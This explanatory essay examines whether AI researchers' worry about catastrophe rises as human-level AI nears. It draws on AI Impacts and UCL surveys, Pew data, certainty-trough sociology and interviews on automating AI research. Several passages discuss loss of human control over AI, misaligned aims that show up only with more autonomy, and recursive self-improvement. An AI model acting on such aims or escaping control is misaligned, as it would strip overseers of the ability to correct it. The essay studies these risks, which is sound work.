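# Why AI capability researchers grow more worried as their own goals get closer

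## What is claimed, and how worry and nearness are measured

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the attempt to build machines that can do what people do by thinking. Since the 1950s, part of the field has aimed to build a machine that could do all of it. In the 2020s that aim began to look attainable, and some of the people who had spent their careers on it then said they were alarmed. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), calls to slow AI down used to come from sceptics, academics and local opponents of data centres, but now increasingly come from company co-founders and chief scientists.

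Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist of OpenAI, is an example of this puzzle. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), he recalls that early results in mid-2023 made his team confident it could scale up models that reason step by step. He and a colleague spent that night at the office trying to take in that they would live to see machines meaningfully smarter than themselves. Three years later, he steers OpenAI's research towards AI that improves AI because he believes the company can't stay at the front of the field any other way. In the same essay, he hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become common.

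Researchers worried about intelligent machines before such machines were near. In 1951 the mathematician Alan Turing considered them "remote" but "not astronomically remote" (*Mocking AI Panic*), and still called them a danger that "can give us anxiety" (quoted in Wilks, 2019, *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*). Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, warned that people who start a machine too fast to interrupt should be sure they have given it the purpose they really want. The statistician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that an "ultraintelligent" machine would be the last invention people need to make, provided it was "docile enough" to tell them how to control it, a condition Barrat stresses in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*.

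### The people and the goal

A capability researcher works to make AI systems able to do more, while a safety researcher works to make them less dangerous. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) counts work as safety research if its main aim is to reduce risk beyond any reduction that comes from improved capabilities.

In practice, the line between capability and safety research is blurred. Pachocki points to reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and developers train the model towards the ones they prefer. It is a safety technique that was also key to making the first AI assistants, so anyone who worked on it did both kinds of research. This overlap complicates any count of alarmed insiders, because worry is unsurprising in people whose job is to look for danger. The more than 1,000 company employees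 who signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement on slowing AI, include Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, and Anca Dragan, who leads safety and alignment work at Google.

A frontier laboratory is a company that trains the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Training means repeating a simple optimisation step an enormous number of times on very large computers. Pachocki says that the resulting models are grown more than designed, and that large training runs are experiments whose results sometimes surprise the people who run them. Staff may also work with unreleased models, so they can have evidence that outsiders lack.

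The goal has gone by several names, which mean different things. "Human-level AI" is the loosest. OpenAI's term is artificial general intelligence, or AGI, which it defines as AI that can outperform humans at most economically valuable work, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Survey researchers prefer high-level machine intelligence, or HLMI. For Grace and colleagues, HLMI exists when machines without help can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Müller and Bostrom, who surveyed experts in 2012 and 2013, set a much lower bar in *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025), requiring only a machine that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. Superintelligence goes beyond all of these. An early version is Good's ultraintelligent machine, which far surpasses the cleverest person in every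 intellectual activity.

So one machine could meet Müller and Bostrom's standard and fall well short of Grace's. Pachocki adds that an AI system can become very useful or very dangerous by surpassing enough human abilities, without matching all of them. A researcher may therefore feel that the goal is close while still giving a distant date for HLMI.

The terms alignment and generalisation also recur in researchers' accounts of what worries them. Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what its developers or users intend. Pachocki splits it into whether the system tries to accomplish the goal it has been given and whether it holds to broader principles when instructions are unclear or the situation is new. He says the difficulty is generalisation, because a system that behaves well in training may behave differently in situations that training did not cover, and more capable systems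 encounter such situations more often.

Recursive self-improvement means AI systems doing the research that produces more capable AI systems. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, explains that the two ideas are linked because each generation might build the next faster than people could, and a flaw in a system's aims might not show until the system has more autonomy. In September 2026, AI systems were still doing only part of this research. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI said people still set its research priorities, and that more than half of the successful tasks that took its AI agents four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention.

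### Four things people call worry

Worry can mean the probability a researcher assigns to catastrophe, often shortened to "P(doom)". Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, cites a range from effectively zero (the AI researcher Yann LeCun) to 99 percent (the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy). Such estimates may differ partly because people define doom differently. It can mean human extinction, permanent loss of human power or some wider existential catastrophe, as *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), uses a far lower threshold, counting more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses as catastrophic. Its experts gave "dangerous capabilities" a 21.5 percent chance of leading to such a catastrophe by 2030. Forecasting tournaments that set the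 threshold at 800 million deaths produced estimates between 0.01 and 0.35 percent for the same year.

A probability also needs a condition or a date. Conditional risk is the chance of catastrophe given that someone builds advanced AI. The long-running surveys of AI researchers measure conditional risk. In the wording that appears in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), respondents assume that HLMI "will at some point exist" and then divide 100 percent among outcomes from extremely good to extremely bad. Risk within a horizon is the chance that, before a stated date, someone builds advanced AI and it causes catastrophe. A shorter timeline (an earlier forecast for when some level of AI will arrive) can raise the risk within a horizon without changing the conditional risk.

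Even with the terms fixed, the survey estimates are unreliable. Grace and colleagues asked one group for the chance that AI advances cause human extinction or a similarly severe loss of human power, and the median answer was 5 percent. They asked another group for the chance that this happens because people cannot control advanced AI, and the median was 10 percent. The second event is a narrower case of the first, so a consistent forecaster could not give it a higher probability. A change of a few percentage points between two surveys is therefore weak evidence that worry has changed, unless the wording stayed the same.

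Worry can also mean a ranking of concerns. For example, the signers of the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement, reproduced in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a "global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war, but gave no probability. Rankings and probabilities often differ. Saeri and colleagues' experts placed overreliance on AI eighth among 24 risks when they picked their top three concerns, but twentieth when they rated severity. Experts rated severity only within their own specialities, while everyone voted on top concerns, which may explain some of the gap. Among Grace and colleagues' respondents, 86 percent thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, but the researchers could not tell whether respondents found it especially likely, especially disastrous or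 both.

Support for slowing down is also distinct, and it varies in strength. The October 2025 statement on superintelligence, printed in the AI Safety Newsletter, called for a prohibition until there was broad scientific consensus on safety and strong public support. The employees who signed in July 2026 asked only for the tools that would make a slowdown possible. Grace and colleagues asked which pace of progress would leave people most optimistic for humanity, assuming any change would affect all projects equally. About 35 percent chose slower and 38 percent faster. The answers might differ without that assumption, because a researcher who wants everyone to slow down can still refuse to do so alone.

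People who think the danger is high also do not always favour going slowly. Good (1965) opened *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* by saying that human survival depended on building the machine early. Pachocki thinks the strongest argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly is the need for defences against other people's AI.

The last meaning of worry is personal sacrifice, such as resigning, giving up pay or turning down work. It deserves attention because people rarely give up a salary over a mild concern. But people also resign over bosses, money and strategy, and a frightened researcher may stay because they believe a more careless one would replace them.

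Suppose a researcher named Ana answers the same questions in 2021 and 2026. For simplicity, assume that any catastrophe would follow soon after AGI arrives.

| What Ana is asked | 2021 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that AGI exists by 2040 | 20% | 90% |
| Chance of catastrophe if someone builds it | 10% | 8% |
| Chance of catastrophe from AGI by 2040 | 2% | 7.2% |
| Place of "loss of control" among her concerns | 1st | 2nd, behind cyberattacks |
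| Should AI development slow down? | No | Yes, if all companies slow together |
| Has she left her job? | No | No |

Ana's estimate of conditional risk has fallen a little because alignment methods have improved, but her timeline has shortened so much that her estimate of the risk by 2040 has more than tripled. Loss of control is lower on her list of worries only because cyberattacks have moved above it. She now supports a joint slowdown, and she stays in her job because she thinks she can do more from inside. A survey of conditional risk would show her as slightly less worried, a petition would show her as newly alarmed, and a count of resignations would not include her.

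### Near in time and near to the work

"Closer" also has two meanings. One is nearness in time, or how soon people expect to reach the goal. Researchers measure this through forecasts, which depend heavily on how the question is asked. Grace and colleagues asked some people for the year by which HLMI would have a 50 percent chance of being feasible, and others for its probability by fixed years. The 50 percent point was 17 years away in the first format and 34 in the second. When they asked about automating all occupations instead of all tasks, which sounds nearly the same, the 50 percent date moved from 2047 to 2116.

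Nearness to the work is how directly a person takes part in building the technology. An engineer who runs training at a frontier laboratory is very near, a professor who publishes on machine learning is less near, and a philosopher who writes about AI risk is further away still. The two kinds of nearness vary independently, so the engineer may expect HLMI in thirty years while the philosopher expects it in three. Surveys often measure nearness to the work only roughly. Grace and colleagues, for example, invited people who had published at six leading AI venues, which doesn't require having worked on a frontier model.

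### Four claims and what would support them

The claim that AI researchers grow more worried as their goal gets closer may mean that the field's average worry has risen. Showing this requires asking comparable samples the same question over several years. The series begins in 2016, when respondents gave a 5 percent probability to an "extremely bad" long-run outcome, according to *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). Later comparisons are difficult because the field is growing fast, and newcomers can shift the average without anyone changing their mind. Differences in who replies can also shift it. Grace and colleagues heard from 15 percent of the people they contacted, and the response rate in Müller and Bostrom's survey ranged from 10 percent in one group to 65 percent in another.

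A different claim is that particular people have changed their minds. The best evidence for it is a pair of dated statements by one person on one question, with a reason for the change. Good left such a pair. In a 1998 biographical note, which Barrat found among his papers, he wrote that he now suspected the word "survival" in the opening sentence of his 1965 paper should be "extinction". His reason was that international competition would keep people from stopping the machines. He did not say that the machines had come any closer, so his change of mind is real but doesn't support a link between worry and nearness. Because conversions make better stories than steady opinions, measuring how common they are would require choosing the people first and then looking up what each of them said over the years, including those who grew calmer.

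Others mean that insiders worry more than outsiders. This claim compares groups at a single date, so it could hold even if nobody's opinion had changed in a decade. Both groups would need to answer the same question and be alike in other respects, which they seldom are. People who already take the danger seriously may seek jobs at frontier laboratories. Familiarity with the arguments also matters. Field found that the experts who knew least about AI safety were also the least concerned about catastrophe. Dividing people into only two groups may also be too simple. Sociologists of technology describe a certainty trough, in which people one step removed from making a technology are surer of it than either its makers or its outside critics. If AI follows that pattern, whether insiders worry more depends on which outsiders they are compared with.

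Finally, researchers may be saying more openly what they already thought. Stating a view in public that differs from one's private view is called preference falsification. Showing that it has declined requires a private record older than the public statement, such as anonymous survey answers, letters or internal memos. Memory is weaker evidence, as when Pachocki writes in 2026 that he was already wondering in 2023 how to alert people. Some caution persists. Of the 1,134 signatures on the employee statement that akrolsmir (2026) copied in *Pacing the Frontier* on 28 July, 267 were anonymous. A run of open letters would look the same whether researchers had become more worried or only more candid, and only anonymous answers from before and after could distinguish the two.

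## What surveys of AI researchers show from 2016 to 2026

The longest record of what AI researchers expect comes from AI Impacts, a Berkeley research group. Katja Grace led its survey in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, and the results of the first three rounds are public. According to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), almost all of that year's questions were the same as in the two earlier rounds. The series is therefore the best evidence on whether the field's average worry has risen as its goal has come closer.

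In 2016 Grace's team surveyed researchers who had published at NeurIPS and ICML, two leading machine learning conferences, and 352 of them replied, about 21 percent. In 2022 the team surveyed researchers who had published at the same two conferences more recently, and 738 replied, about 17 percent. In 2023 it added three more conferences and a journal and contacted about 20,000 people, of whom 2,778, or 15 percent, replied.

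The 2022 and 2023 rounds happen to make a good before-and-after comparison. Grace and colleagues collected the 2022 answers between June and early August, a few months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. They collected the 2023 answers in October, after ChatGPT had brought AI to wide public attention and thousands of people had signed two open letters about its dangers. If researchers' worry rises as soon as the goal looks closer, it should have risen between these two rounds.

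A survey about AI risk could easily attract mainly people who worry about AI risk. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, an October 2025 reply to critics, Grace describes what the team did to prevent this. The 2023 invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress". The team paid participants about $50 each and sent many reminders. Before the survey opened, the team also had trial respondents think aloud while answering, to learn how they understood the questions.

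### How the survey asks about catastrophe

Nearly every respondent considers something like human extinction in two kinds of question. In one, the conditional question, respondents assume that HLMI will exist and divide 100 percent among five possible outcomes for humanity "in the long run": extremely good, on balance good, more or less neutral, on balance bad and extremely bad. The questionnaire gives "rapid growth in human flourishing" as an example of an extremely good outcome and "human extinction" as an example of an extremely bad one. Because extinction is only an example, respondents could reasonably count a permanent worldwide dictatorship as extremely bad too.

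The other kind of question is directly about extinction, and AI Impacts randomly assigned respondents one of three versions. In 2023 about half gave the probability of "future AI advances causing human extinction" or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of the species. About a quarter gave the probability of this happening within one hundred years. The remaining quarter gave the probability that people's inability to control advanced AI would cause such a disaster. None of the three versions is conditional on HLMI existing.

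The conditional question dates from 2016, so it gives the longest comparison. It sets no date, so the answers could stay flat even as the risk of catastrophe by any particular year rises.

### Earlier dates and an unchanged median

| AI Impacts survey | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 352 | 738 | 2,778 |
| Year with a 50% chance of HLMI | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| Median chance of an "extremely bad" outcome | 5% | 5% | 5% |
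| Mean chance of an "extremely bad" outcome | – | 14% | 9% |
| Share wanting society to give AI safety research more priority | just under 50% | 69% | 70% |

Each respondent gave three pairs of years and probabilities for HLMI, for example a 10 percent chance within ten years. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's three pairs and averaged the curves. Each HLMI date is the year in which the average curve reached 50 percent.

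Between the summer of 2022 and the autumn of 2023, the expected date of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) moved 13 years closer, from 37 years away to 24. Among respondents who were asked to name years for fixed probabilities, a shift that large would arise by chance in about one in ten thousand surveys if opinion had not changed. The expected date for automating every occupation also moved earlier, from 2164 to 2116. The median estimate of the chance of an extremely bad outcome did not change.

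Researchers revised some expectations much more than others. The year by which they saw a 10 percent chance of HLMI moved only from 2029 to 2027, so they had already allowed for a small chance of very early arrival. For 32 tasks in both rounds, such as folding laundry or writing a hit song, the expected dates moved one year earlier on average, and 11 moved later.

From 2016 to 2022, by contrast, the HLMI date moved by only one year, and the date for automating every occupation moved from 2136 to 2164. Of the 18 specific tasks that AI Impacts had asked about in 2016, researchers in 2022 and 2023 expected 15 to take longer than the 2016 respondents had. Yet the share of researchers who wanted society to give more priority to safety research rose by about twenty percentage points between 2016 and 2022.

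The most pessimistic group also grew. Grace found that the share of respondents who gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 50 percent chance rose from 3 percent in 2016 to 9 percent in 2022. Both groups were small. Three percent of the 2016 sample is at most eleven people, so a handful of different replies could have changed the figure noticeably. Still, this increase, which the median did not show, is the clearest sign in the series that some researchers' estimate of the danger had gone up.

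The simple claim that worry rises as the goal gets closer therefore fits the series badly. Between 2016 and 2022, support for safety research and the pessimistic tail both grew while the expected date of HLMI barely changed. HLMI did get about eight years closer in that period, because six years passed and the expected date did not recede. But the following year brought it 13 years closer, and the median risk stayed the same, support for safety research rose by one point, and the mean risk fell from 14 to 9 percent.

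Three survey rounds give only two changes to compare, and something other than timelines could explain both. Public discussion of AI risk grew a great deal between 2016 and 2022, so researchers may have met new arguments. The baseline for the safety question also shifts, because respondents judge whether safety research deserves more priority than it has at the time. If society spent more on safety in 2023 than in 2022, a steady 70 percent could hide rising demand for it.

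The median can also miss changes in opinion. People who estimate small probabilities tend to write round numbers, and many write 5 percent. AI Impacts notes that the 2023 median would still be 5 percent after correcting for a good many missing answers from unconcerned people. With so many identical answers around the middle of the distribution, opinions can shift on both sides without moving the median.

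The mean has the opposite weakness, because a few very high answers pull it up. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* gives a median of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent for the version of the extinction question that half the 2023 respondents answered. Most researchers thought the probability was small, but a minority thought it was very large. No single number describes both groups, so a claim that AI researchers have become more or less afraid needs to specify which part of the distribution moved.

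Researchers' other beliefs about what would follow HLMI were just as stable, and by 2023 they had changed much less than forecasts of when HLMI would arrive. Grace and colleagues described an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems do nearly all research and technological progress becomes more than ten times faster within five years. In both 2022 and 2023, the median respondent gave the argument for this an even chance of being broadly correct. In both 2016 and 2023, the median respondent gave a 10 percent chance that AI would be vastly better than humans at every profession within two years of HLMI. The median chance of this happening within thirty years of HLMI rose from 50 to 60 percent.

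A researcher can be optimistic overall and still see a 5 percent chance of disaster. In 2023, 68 percent of respondents thought good outcomes from high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) were more likely than bad ones, and 48 percent of those optimists gave at least a 5 percent chance to an extremely bad outcome. About a third of all respondents therefore held both views. Similarly, 59 percent of pessimists gave at least a 5 percent chance to an extremely good outcome.

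In 2019, between the first two AI Impacts rounds, Baobao Zhang and colleagues surveyed 524 researchers who had had papers accepted at NeurIPS or ICML, the same two conferences AI Impacts had used. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) covers the survey's questions on ethics and policy. A strong majority of the researchers wanted safety research to get more priority. *Forecasting AI Progress*, by the same team, covers timelines and risk. The researchers gave a 50 percent chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2060, and their median estimate of the chance of an extremely bad outcome was 2 percent.

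In 2019, a comparable group gave nearly the same date as AI Impacts' respondents did in 2016 and 2022, but estimated less than half the risk. Zhang's team worded the question slightly differently and defined the machine differently. These differences seem a more likely explanation for the lower figure than researchers becoming less worried by 2019 and more worried again by 2022. Either way, two surveys of similar people can give very different results when the wording isn't fixed.

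### The dispute over the wording

Several researchers object to the AI Impacts questions. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, the field's main scientific society, declined an invitation to take part in 2023. He had read the questions and thought many of them took an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". He particularly disliked the instruction to assume that someone will build high-level machine intelligence (HLMI).

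Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the survey and later regretted it. He objected that the questions invite speculation about human extinction without specifying how AI would cause it. One person who answers 5 percent may be imagining an engineered plague and another a slow loss of political control, but the results don't distinguish between them.

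Grace replies, in part, that half of the respondents considered misinformation, inequality and help for authoritarian rulers before the questionnaire mentioned extinction even as an example. As for Dietterich's complaint, assuming HLMI for the sake of a question is different from predicting it, but a reader can easily overlook the condition and mistake a 5 percent chance of disaster given HLMI for a 5 percent chance overall. The best answer to him is that the direct extinction questions, which don't assume HLMI, also produced medians of 5 or 10 percent.

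That doesn't answer van Erven, because respondents cannot supply a mechanism they have not thought about, and many had thought about it very little. Grace still defends collecting their guesses. She argues that people have often assumed nobody who works in AI worries about existential risk, and that the survey shows this is false even if the exact numbers are poor. Grace and colleagues also concede in their paper that AI researchers are experts in AI research, not in forecasting.

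These objections cast more doubt on the 5 percent estimate itself than on its lack of change between surveys. If mentioning extinction makes people give higher probabilities than they otherwise would, 5 percent is higher than what researchers believe. Grace also discusses the possibility that people with little practice in probabilities write 5 percent when they mean something far smaller. But both distortions would have affected the 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys in much the same way.

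Answers to the timeline questions show a distortion that persisted across surveys. In all three rounds, the dates for automating all tasks and all occupations were more than sixty years apart. Grace and colleagues don't know why. Only the occupations question had respondents first consider four particular jobs, including surgeon and truck driver, and then try to think of one that would be among the last to be automated. That may have brought difficult cases to mind.

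The forecast dates for both questions moved earlier between 2022 and 2023. Asking respondents for probabilities by fixed years produces later dates, but even the respondents asked this way in 2023 put HLMI fewer years away than the combined 2022 forecast had. Readers can therefore trust that expectations shifted earlier, even if they doubt the specific date of 2047.

### Who did not answer

About 85 percent of the people AI Impacts contacted for its 2023 survey did not take part. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of methods for forecasting AGI, warns that surveys like this one may overrepresent researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential. Critics of the risk figures usually suspect instead that frightened researchers were more willing to reply.

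Grace has fairly good evidence against a large bias of this second kind. About 95 percent of those who answered any question in 2023 reached the end, so few people can have quit over the questions about extinction. Only 10.3 percent described the social effects of smarter-than-human machines as a particular interest of theirs, which puts a rough upper limit on the share of committed safety researchers. Respondents who had thought about the subject only a little or very little gave the same median risk as everyone else, 5 percent. That last result fits poorly with *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, which found that the experts least familiar with safety research were the least concerned.

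Dietterich stayed away because of his opinions. From a very small informal poll, Grace suggests that people like him could make up something like 10 percent of non-respondents, though she thinks this unlikely. They would then be about 8.5 percent of the 20,000 people invited. Even if all of them would have put the risk at zero, the effect would be modest. If the other non-respondents resembled those who replied, the true median would be the answer now at about the 45th percentile. For the extinction questions, AI Impacts gives that answer as also 5 percent.

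The argument depends on the other non-respondents being similar to respondents. Nobody can check their opinions, but AI Impacts checked some of their demographic details. Women were about two-thirds as likely as the average invitee to take part, and the women who did expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad. People who had taken their first degree in Asia were 84 percent as likely to take part, and they expected HLMI sooner and gave higher median risks. Correcting for this second group's lower participation would make researchers look slightly more worried.

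AI Impacts surveys different people each time, which is a more serious difficulty for identifying a trend. If the researchers of 2016 became much more worried while a larger number of newcomers arrived with little concern, the median could stay at 5 percent. Only a panel survey, in which the same people answer every few years, could rule this out.

Expanding the survey from two venues to six is unlikely to have caused the 13-year change in the HLMI date or hidden a large rise in worry. Grace and colleagues compared the 2023 respondents from NeurIPS and ICML with those from the four added venues and found similar opinions.

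### What researchers say when they choose the worry

In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), social scientists at University College London, criticise AI Impacts for treating researchers as experts with special knowledge of the future. They argue that asking for the probability of a catastrophe hides how uncertain researchers are and excludes other ideas of what counts as a risk. So they asked an open question: "What one thing most worries you about AI?"

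The survey team collected 43,325 articles on AI posted to the preprint server arXiv between January 2020 and February 2024, and invited 99,516 of their authors, chosen at random. The survey ran from 20 June to 22 July 2024, and the team analysed 4,260 responses, about 50 percent more than AI Impacts had in 2023. Of the respondents, 77 percent worked in universities or research organisations, and three-quarters said their jobs mostly involved AI.

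Of those who answered the open question, 3 percent named existential risk. The most common answer was malicious use, at 10.6 percent, followed by misuse, misinformation and job losses. O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that researchers tend to see AI as a normal technology and worry mainly about how people will use it. Among the researchers, 87 percent said that AI's benefits outweigh its risks or are about equal to them, while 9 percent said the risks were greater. In a 2023 survey of the British public, 57 percent said the benefits were greater or about equal, and 28 percent said the risks were greater.

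These figures are compatible with AI Impacts' 5 percent because they come from different questions. A researcher may think that AI has a 5 percent chance of causing extinction and will almost certainly fill elections with false videos. If asked for her single greatest worry, she could sensibly name the videos. She could also say that AI's benefits outweigh its risks.

The 3 percent also depends on how the team sorted the answers. It put "alignment and control" in a separate category, with 4 percent of responses, although some researchers fear a loss of control because it could end in extinction. Together the two categories cover at most 7 percent of responses, since the team could give one answer up to three labels and some answers may be in both. The malicious use category may also include fears of mass killing as well as of fraud. Even on a generous count, only a small minority named existential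 danger as their leading worry in mid-2024.

The 87 percent figure is also easy to misread, because it combines enthusiasts with people who think the benefits and risks are equally large. O'Donovan's team cites a survey of 2,352 AI scientists by Bao and colleagues that separates the two groups. In that survey, 40.9 percent of the scientists saw both high risks and high benefits, while only 20.6 percent were simply positive. Among the public, 21.2 percent saw both high risks and high benefits.

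The two teams also criticise each other's methods. Grace points out that the UCL survey had a response rate of 4 percent, excluded a fifth of its completed questionnaires and reported no effort to measure bias from non-response. O'Donovan's team gives the response rate as 7.6 percent because it counts all 7,595 people who started the survey. The 4,260 people whose answers it used are 4.3 percent of those invited. The team used only completed questionnaires from people who had ticked a consent box, and it did not pay participants.

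A low response rate doesn't show which way the results are skewed, but AI Impacts did more to find out, so its sample deserves somewhat more trust. The UCL question is better for learning what is on researchers' minds when nobody has suggested an answer, but it can't show a trend because the team has asked it only once.

The two surveys agree more closely on the speed of development, where neither found a majority for either side. Tech Brew (2025) reports early results from the UCL survey in which four in ten researchers disagreed with developing AI as quickly as possible, while 29 percent favoured it. Respondents to the 2023 AI Impacts survey were divided almost evenly between preferring slower and faster progress.

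Many researchers may have stayed calm because they doubted that current approaches would lead to AGI. For a report published in 2025, the AAAI ran a smaller survey of 475 people, mostly its members. According to a summary by O'Donovan's team, 76 percent of respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. Their calm is therefore little evidence of how they would feel if they thought AGI was near. In the same survey, 77 percent gave priority to designing systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit, and 23 percent to pursuing AGI directly.

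### The missing years

The published AI Impacts series ends in October 2023. Grace's team ran another round in 2024, and in October 2025 she described the results as "coming soon". Manifold's *The probability of "extremely bad outcomes e.g., human extinction" from AGI* (2024) is a prediction market on whether the next survey's median will be above 5 percent. In late March 2026 its creator extended the deadline because the 2024 results had still not appeared.

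That leaves almost no survey data for the most interesting period. Pachocki's essay and the employees' statement of July 2026 both came more than two years after the last published round. AI systems have since taken over part of the research that produces better AI systems, which in 2023 was mostly a forecast. The median estimate of the chance of an extremely bad outcome may well have risen, or researchers may have again changed their forecast dates without changing their estimate of the danger, but the surveys end too early to show which.

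A newer survey points to greater concern. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) reported that more than half of the AI researchers surveyed favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. Sandle took this as a sign that unease had spread beyond a small group of safety campaigners.

The difference between this majority and the 35 percent who preferred slower progress in 2023 doesn't show that support has grown by half, because the questions differed. Grace and colleagues asked about AI progress as a whole, with every project changing speed together. The newer figure covers only frontier development, and it combines people who want to slow down with people who want to stop. Someone who is happy with most AI research but wants the largest companies to train their next models more slowly might belong to the majority in 2026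 and not to the 35 percent in 2023.

Who answers a survey can affect the results even more than how the questions are worded. The organisers of a public event on AI risk at Harvard University asked their audience an adapted version of AI Impacts' extinction question. The median answer before the event was between 40 and 60 percent, compared with 5 percent among the researchers surveyed in 2023. The organisers attributed the gap partly to who chooses to attend such an event, and partly to changes in the question and two years of AI progress between the surveys.

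Readers would need to know how the pollsters found their researchers, how many of those invited replied, and exactly what the question was before treating the November 2026 figure as part of a trend. Without those details, the figure is a reason to expect that support for slowing down has grown, but weak evidence of how much. It does not measure the probability researchers assign to catastrophe, so it cannot show whether the 5 percent estimate has changed. A better test would put the 2016 question, unchanged, to researchers who published at NeurIPS and ICML in 2026, and ask those who had answered it before to answer it again. This would cost little by the standards of the field.

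## Whether the people closest to the technology worry more

Surveys that don't follow individual researchers over time can still compare groups at a single date. In the broadest comparison, people who work on AI are less worried than the public. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, surveyed 5,410 US adults and 1,013 authors and presenters from 21 AI conferences who lived in the United States. Of the experts, 15 percent were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, compared with 51 percent of the public. Experts were also much less worried about job losses, but 70 percent of them were highly concerned about people getting inaccurate information from AI, slightly more than the public's 66 percent.

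Pew Research Center (2025), which ran the survey, also compared the experts by employer. Of those at private companies, 63 percent expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years, compared with 55 percent of those at universities. Sixty percent of the academics lacked confidence that companies would develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39 percent of the company experts. Both groups held similar views of the government's ability to regulate AI, so the academics were not simply more distrustful of institutions in general.

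Among male experts, 63 percent expected a positive effect, compared with 36 percent of female experts. The difference in optimism between sectors is small by comparison. If companies employ a larger share of men than universities do, that explains part of the difference between sectors. The "private company" category also covers far more than frontier laboratories, and none of these questions was about catastrophe.

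### Certainty and fear

Sociologists have long studied how confidence in knowledge changes with distance from the people who made it. Harry Collins, who spent years observing physicists search for gravitational waves, summed up his view as "distance lends enchantment". People further from a laboratory trust its results more because they don't see the failed runs and judgement calls that the people inside know about.

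*Inventing Accuracy* (MacKenzie, 1990), a history of nuclear missile guidance, describes doubt as lowest among people at a middle distance from the technology. The engineers who produced the missiles' accuracy figures had doubts about them. Officials who were committed to the missile programme, but only used the figures, were the most confident. People who distrusted the programme or preferred a rival technology had the most doubts, including Barry Goldwater, the 1964 presidential candidate, who favoured bombers and disputed the missiles' supposed accuracy. MacKenzie called this pattern the certainty trough, because the confident middle group forms a dip on a graph of uncertainty against distance.

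In AI, the makers would be the researchers who train models. Executives, investors and salespeople would be one step removed, and the outsiders would include campaigners and academics who favour other methods. Collins and MacKenzie would both expect the makers to be less certain than the promoters, but neither idea implies that they will be more afraid.

Doubt can make an engineer more or less worried, depending on what she doubts. Suppose a promoter is sure that developers can control AGI, while an engineer sees a one in five chance that they can't. Her doubt makes her more worried than the promoter. But if the promoter is also sure that AGI will arrive by 2035, and she gives it only an even chance, that second doubt halves the risk she sees by that date. Any doubt that AI will kill everyone also makes her less worried than a campaigner who is certain it will.

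O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that their 2024 survey of AI researchers supports Collins, with more uncertainty among those closest to the technology. Their evidence is mainly that researchers disagree with one another, but a field split between people certain of success and people certain of disaster would show just as much disagreement without anyone being uncertain. The team also had no separate sample of executives or investors for comparison.

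On a more direct measure, the researchers were surer than the public. Five percent of the researchers surveyed answered "don't know" when asked what rules should govern the use of text and images for training AI, compared with 25 percent of the British public in an earlier poll. This isn't a good test of the certainty trough either, because many people who answer "don't know" have never thought about the question.

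### Universities, companies and frontier laboratories

O'Donovan's team also compared sectors and found that researchers in firms were more likely to agree that the public worries too much about the risks of AI. Asked for their greatest worry, 7 percent of researchers in firms named hype, compared with 4 percent of university researchers, and 9 percent named jobs, compared with 7 percent. Environmental damage was the main worry of 2 percent of university researchers and almost nobody in firms.

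Karanam, a member of the team, reports in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that about 3 percent of respondents in both academia and industry named existential risk. But fewer than a quarter of the respondents worked outside universities and research organisations, so the industry figure is based on fewer than thirty people. The survey could easily have missed a modest difference between the sectors.

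For the survey in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly NeurIPS authors, and 111 took part. They rated their agreement with statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The statement "catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated" averaged 3.57 among industry professionals, 3.27 among academics and 1.57 among AI safety researchers.

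At most 18 of the respondents worked in industry, so chance could easily explain the 0.3-point gap between industry and academia. The safety researchers differed from both groups by far more, but most of them had come through a single AI safety fellowship, which also funded the survey. People who apply for such a fellowship probably take the danger seriously already.

The best evidence on frontier laboratories comes from interviews. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, including seven at frontier companies, four who had left such companies and nine academics. Twenty of the 25 considered the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Their most common reason was that it would speed up every other danger.

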